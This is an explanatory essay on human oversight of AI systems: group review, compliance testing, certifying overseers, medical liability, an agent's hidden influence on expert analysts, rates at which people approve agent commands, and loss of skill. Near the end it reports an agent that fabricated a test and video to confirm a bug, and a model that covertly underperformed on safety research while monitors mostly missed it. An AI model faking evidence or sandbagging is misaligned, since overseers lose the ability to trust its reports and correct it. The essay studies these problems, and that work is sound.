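The EDPS also recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated if the people who make it rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This is a sensible default, because the organisation must then show that its overseers do something useful.

A more serious objection to Green is that waiting for evidence can leave claimants with more wrong decisions. Suppose officials working alone get 150 claims in 1,000 wrong, while an accurate system with poor reviewers gets 105 wrong. While the department spends time proving that its reviewers are effective, claimants face 45 more errors per 1,000 claims. In most cases, Green would leave decisions with people until research shows a benefit, but those people haven't been tested either. A department could reduce these extra errors by running the system on a small random share of claims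 while it collects the evidence, and by measuring officials who work without the system in the same way.

### Institutions built on distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux agrees with Green that institutions should justify their oversight with evidence, but expects this to be hard where people disagree about which outcomes are fair. He also looks for oversight designs that work even if some overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, because voters can more safely trust a government that has to face elections and courts.

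Laux applies this both to people who take part in a decision and to those who check it later, such as auditors. He proposes six principles: justification, fixed terms, group decisions, limited powers, accountability through appeals and courts, and transparency. For example, an auditor who hopes a company will hire them again has a reason to be lenient, so Laux suggests rotating auditors, though he accepts that a new auditor needs time to learn how the system works.

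Group decisions guard against a careless or dishonest individual, but their effect on accuracy depends on the voting rule. Suppose the overseer described earlier, who catches 60% of errors and overturns 10% of right decisions, works with colleagues who have the same rates but make mistakes independently. The machine makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions.

| Rule for overriding the machine | Errors caught | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
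|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 300 | 950 | 1,150 |
| Either of two can override | 420 | 1,805 | 1,885 |
| Both of two must agree | 180 | 95 | 415 |
| Two out of three must agree | 324 | 266 | 442 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before overriding the machine turns harmful review into useful review. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, the AI Act instead requires two people to agree with the machine. With some exceptions, an authority may act on a match only if both have separately confirmed it, so either can block it. This catches most wrong matches but also rejects many right ones, which makes sense if a wrong match could lead to an arrest. Laux thinks two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgement and would add a third. In this example, however, requiring two to agree before overriding leaves slightly fewer errors than a majority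 vote of three. Real reviewers would gain less than the table shows, because the same blurred photograph can mislead them all.

### Checklists and experiments

When the duties in Article 14 take effect, somebody will have to decide whether an organisation has met them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two methods. An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they spot and correct bad outputs.

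A checklist takes little effort, but an overseer can pass it and still be ineffective. The official who turned 100 errors into 105 could have had the training, the warning about automation bias and the button. An experiment would reveal the problem, but it needs people who know how to run one, and its results may not apply to another office or a later version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear. This approach would miss the official, whose checklist result would be clear. An auditor could instead test a random sample of offices, including some with perfect checklists.

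Some duties are hard to test by either method. No agreed measure exists of whether an overseer is sufficiently "aware" of automation bias, and competing definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

### What certifying an overseer would involve

Some professions already test people who look for rare problems. EU rules require airport X-ray operators to renew their certification at least every three years, and specialists who read mammograms for Britain's national screening programme regularly practise on difficult cases with known answers. A benefits department could do something similar, but it would have to test how well its officials work with a particular system.

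It would need a set of claims with known answers, which it could build by rechecking past claims and planting some errors. Wrong decisions should be about as common in the test as in real work.

The pass mark should depend on how many errors the department will tolerate. Suppose the system gets 100 claims in 1,000 wrong, and the department wants no more than 80 errors after review. An official who wrongly overturns 2% of the 900 right decisions adds 18 errors, so they must catch at least 38 of the system's 100 errors. If the official wrongly overturns 5%, that adds 45 errors, and they must catch at least 65.

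Luck also affects the score. An official who catches 50 errors and overturns 18 right decisions in a test of 1,000 files leaves 68 errors, but the uncertainty is about 13 either way. With only 400 files, it would be about 20, too large to show that the official meets the limit of 80. If the department set the pass mark at 80 on the 1,000-file test, someone whose true figure was just over 80 would pass almost half the time. A pass mark of 69 would cut that to about one time in 20, but it would also fail some officials who are good enough.

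At four minutes a file, 1,000 files take almost two working weeks. The department could spread this over months by mixing the test files into ordinary work. It could also give 20 officials 50 files each, which would show whether review works on average but not which officials are good at it.

A certificate should apply to one person working with one version of one system, because a reviewer who reduces errors can start adding them once an update makes the system more accurate. The department should retest reviewers at regular intervals and after each major update or change in the rules.

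### The legal risk of disagreeing

A certified overseer may still follow the machine if disagreeing with it is risky for them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research in which members of the public act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In an experiment described in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025), more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the sign and the radiologist disagreed.

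The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's correct answer made the mistake look worse. The harsher judgment may be partly fair, because a warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. But the jurors saw only a case where the AI was right, and a radiologist may have correctly dismissed dozens of false alarms that never reached a court. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

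Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 people judged the same missed bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A hospital that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to require two readings, though judging first did not reliably protect the physicians in the heart-sound trial from bad advice.

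Other research finds that jurors also care about ordinary medical practice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. All three groups judged it less reasonable to reject a recommendation of standard care than to accept it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable.

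A doctor who rejects a recommendation of standard care also gives unusual care, so this comparison mixes the effect of rejecting the AI's advice with the effect of the care itself. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two. Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had advised against it. They rated the unusual dose 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. The AI's agreement raised ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German adults, agreement clearly raised ratings only for the standard dose, and among German physicians only for the unusual one.

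All of these participants judged short written cases, without lawyers or jury deliberation, and courts have decided few real cases of this kind. But doctors may respond to the risk of being sued before courts settle the law. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, and a radiologist correctly thinks that only two show a bleed but can't tell which two. Following up all 100 flags means 98 needless scans, over which few patients would sue. Dismissing them all means two missed bleeds and perhaps two lawsuits that the radiologist is likely to lose. A missed bleed is so serious that following up every flag may be right here. But a radiologist who fears being sued will also follow up flags where the extra tests do more harm than good, which researchers call defensive medicine.

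The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law could make the imbalance worse if it protected doctors who follow bad AI advice but not doctors who mistakenly reject good advice. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish how well their products perform. Publishing this would give jurors the error rates that made them more lenient. A hospital that tests its radiologists could also give jurors the radiologists' records. A jury might think differently about one missed bleed if it knew that the radiologist had dismissed 300 other flags that year and been right about 298.

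## Can people oversee machines that know more than they do?

A hospital can find out that a radiologist was right about 298 of 300 flags, because later scans and the patients' health show which flags were correct. An overseer who can't check a machine's work and never learns how its decisions turned out can't calibrate their trust in it. They also lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

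This problem arises when the overseer can neither judge the machine's work nor see the result. A large gap in ability is not enough to cause it. The best chess programs beat every human player, but even a beginner can learn how far to trust one, because every game ends with a result.

By late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little help) often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose the benefits department asks an agent to rewrite the program that calculates housing payments. A programmer might need as long to check every line as to write it, so an overseer with an hour to approve the work can only skim it.

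The department would still notice some mistakes, but these can mislead it about how reliable the agent is. Suppose the agent gets 10 of 100 such tasks wrong. Six of the mistakes crash the program, and four miscalculate payments without anyone noticing. The department sees only the six crashes, so it expects the agent to be right 94% of the time instead of 90%. An update then prevents five of the crashes but none of the miscalculations. The department sees failures fall from six to one, while the actual number falls from ten to five. It now sees only one in five of the agent's mistakes, down from six in ten.

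### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Some expert work has no single right answer to check. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of that assumption. Anthropic makes the agent they studied. Joren and Tamkin work there, and Herdagdelen took part through its fellowship programme.

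The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for farms. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%.

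*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four analytical decisions they faced on the way to the recommendation, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield for the money spent on running the farm | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare how much they changed over time |
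| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

Such choices can determine the result. Suppose the service raises output by 6% on small farms and 1% on large ones, and that half the farms are large and grow 80% of the crop. The average gain is 3.5% if every farm counts equally, which meets the board's threshold, but only 2% if each farm counts in proportion to its production.

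For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the trial, reports that no participant guessed that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

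On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, about 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin flip given the agent the other option. Participants would have made the other 28% independently, agreeing with the agent on about half of them by chance, which brings the total agreement to 86%.

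In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The agent still influenced the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical decisions, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reserves the final decision for a person may therefore have less control than they think if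 an agent has shaped every earlier step.

### What the analysts said about their choices

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may appear. Someone who has to justify a statistical method normally explains why the method is suitable, not who suggested it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded participants or they went along with it without being persuaded.

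People can fail to report what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally, but the students admitted the influence and most of the agents denied it. An institution that reads its overseers' written reasons will therefore learn little about how much they defer to the machine, because a fluent reason may have come from the machine.

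### How far the result carries

The agent had instructions to argue for one side, which probably made it more influential than an agent that presented both sides. The trial used a single task with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though a 72-point effect is too large for that to explain much of it. The trial doesn't show that a human colleague who argued just as well would have had less influence.

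IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

The agent also prevented a lot of bad work. According to the same report, 55% of analyses done without the agent had a serious flaw in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. Coin flips determined the agent's preferences but not who had an agent, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap is very large. Banning the agent to protect analysts' independence might make a department's analyses more independent, but many more of them might be wrong.

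### Over-reliance without a right answer

Over-reliance, as defined so far, occurs only when someone accepts a wrong answer. The analysts who followed the agent chose a defensible option, so by this definition they did not over-rely on it.

The analyst seems to have done nothing wrong in this one decision. They heard an honest argument for a reasonable choice on a subject they didn't know well, and accepting it saved time. The harm appears when thousands of decisions are based on the same preference.

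Suppose the benefits department has 1,000 claims in which it is unclear whether two flatmates live as a couple, and careful officials working alone would say "couple" in half of them. An AI assistant favours "couple" every time, and officials follow it as often as the analysts followed their agent, so they say "couple" in 860 claims instead of 500. An auditor who reviewed any of the extra 360 decisions on its own would find it defensible, but 360 households have lost money because of a preference nobody at the department chose.

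Outside the trial, nobody assigns the agent's preferences at random. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Teams that all use it may therefore agree with one another and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) note that independent human teams who test the same hypothesis on the same data regularly reach conflicting conclusions. They got similar variety from AI analysts, but they varied the model and the instructions to get it.

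For judgement calls, over-reliance could mean that the machine's preference decides more than the institution intended. A department can measure this without knowing any right answers by reversing the assistant's preference on a random sample of test files and counting how many decisions change. If the department only wants similar claims treated alike, it might accept officials following the assistant, once somebody has openly chosen the assistant's preference. But if it has promised claimants an official's own judgement, a figure like 72% means it has broken that promise.

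Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the person's view first. Asking first may not be enough, since participants who already had a view often abandoned it. Turner wants analysts to be able to explain how their conclusions would change under other choices, and an agent makes this easy to find out. Four decisions with two options each give 16 analyses. An analyst who has the agent run all 16 might learn that 14 support extending the service, or that the answer depends entirely on how farms are weighted. In the second case, the board should choose the weighting itself.

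### Approving an agent's requests

Programmers have more practice than most people at overseeing agents. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but most commands are safe, so a user who read every request carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

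In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the system never ran. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

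Auto mode also blocked 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that the testers rejected. It missed 116 dangerous commands in total, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. Asking people to approve every command that auto mode had passed would therefore have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have interrupted them constantly.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. The experiment also compared only catch rates, and a check that blocks dangerous commands may block safe ones too. But these limitations are unlikely to fully explain such a low catch rate for clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, so many users no longer approve each action.

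The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. They may reject a good plan because they wanted something else, which they know and the agent doesn't. A person who can't tell whether a command will delete the wrong files may easily tell that the agent has misunderstood the job.

People also change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in.

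Anthropic plausibly interprets this as active monitoring, but nobody checked whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Users who approve fewer steps in advance also have more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some of them may have worked this way from the start.

The agent can also hand a decision back to the user on its own initiative. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure, but gives no protection when it is confident and wrong.

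### Losing the skill to check

Monitoring requires knowledge that people mostly acquire by doing the work. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem in industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But an operator who only monitors gets out of practice, and the job is unusually hard when something has gone wrong.

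Bainbridge thought knowledge fades without use, as manual skill does, because people remember best what they use often and learn whether their ideas work by trying them. The first operators of an automated plant had run it by hand and could draw on that experience, but later operators would never have had it. The Allegheny County staff who compensated for faulty risk scores were like those first operators, because they had learned to screen calls before the score existed.

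Bainbridge also saw that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, the person can't check in real time that it has weighed them correctly. They can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi revisited the problem of oversight and lost skill for present-day AI in a 2026 position paper.

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in two periods of about three months each, one before its introduction and one after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards (a difference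 of 6.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study, published in 2025, was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and fatigue could explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to a machine that pointed things out. Less careful searching might be easier to reverse than lost skill, but the patients examined without the AI were worse off either way.

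Programmers have similar worries. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and some feared losing the skills they need to check the AI's code. The survey recorded their impressions and did not test their skills. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions suggests that such skills matter. People mostly decided what to build and the agent decided how, and people who knew the subject of the work succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors.

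*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes how expertise can help. Twenty professionals with different amounts of data-science experience used the same agent on the same hiring test, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, but they finished less, so an employer that measured only completion would have ranked them lower.

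Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by running the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or by training on a simulator if that was too risky. A benefits department could likewise have each official decide one file in 20 without the machine. This would take some time, but it would keep the officials' knowledge current and show the department whether their unaided decisions were getting worse. Some skills aren't worth this effort. Officials hardly need long division to oversee the machine, but they can't recognise a wrong decision if they have forgotten which income counts towards a claim.

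### Checking can be easier than producing

An overseer can often check a machine's work with much less ability than the machine needs to do it. Most people need some effort to find the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest important case. A proof can take years to find, but a program called a proof assistant can check every step if someone writes the proof in its formal language. A person then doesn't need to follow the argument or trust whoever found it. They only have to judge whether the statement proved is the one they wanted, and a careful mathematician can do that far more reliably than they can check 200 pages of argument. Mistakes are still possible. In the proof assistant Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers can't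 be negative. Someone who overlooks this could read a correct theorem as a different claim.

Most work has no such checker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available checks, with proof assistants at the top, followed by software tests, physical experiments, human judgement and an AI model's own opinion. Of the 24 automated research systems it examines, 83% have public code, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run are public for only 38%. It also cites a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its own correct results from flawed ones.

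A check is only useful if the machine can't fake it. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu recounts asking an OpenAI agent which change to a program had introduced a bug. The agent named a plausible change and said a test had confirmed it. When Luu asked for proof, the agent supplied a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. Something still felt wrong, so Luu ran both versions by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial setting to produce the failure. Luu did not feel qualified to write a test for this kind of bug, but could see whether the program worked. The agent's next answer was correct, and Luu still thought the exercise had saved a lot of time.

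Checking that an agent has missed nothing is still hard, as with the omissions described earlier. If an agent says a program has a security flaw, it can show an engineer a successful attack, but the engineer has nothing comparable to look at when the agent says the program has no flaws.

A second machine may help by pointing out what the first left out. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they had not read. Two AI models that had read it argued for opposite answers and could quote from the text. The human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, so people can sometimes choose correctly between two parties who both know more than they do. The method may work less well on judgement calls, because these questions had definite answers and the judges could rely on the quotations being real.

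People have also noticed problems that automated checks missed. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its staff had seen a model quietly do worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect this.

The department with the rewritten housing program could use several of these advantages. Nobody there can read all the code in an hour, but they can run the old and new programs on 5,000 past claims. Suppose the programs differ on 40 of them. An official who knows the benefit rules but can't program can work out the correct payment for those 40 by hand and learn which program was right. The comparison would miss any mistake that both programs share, so the official should also check a random sample of the claims on which the programs agree.
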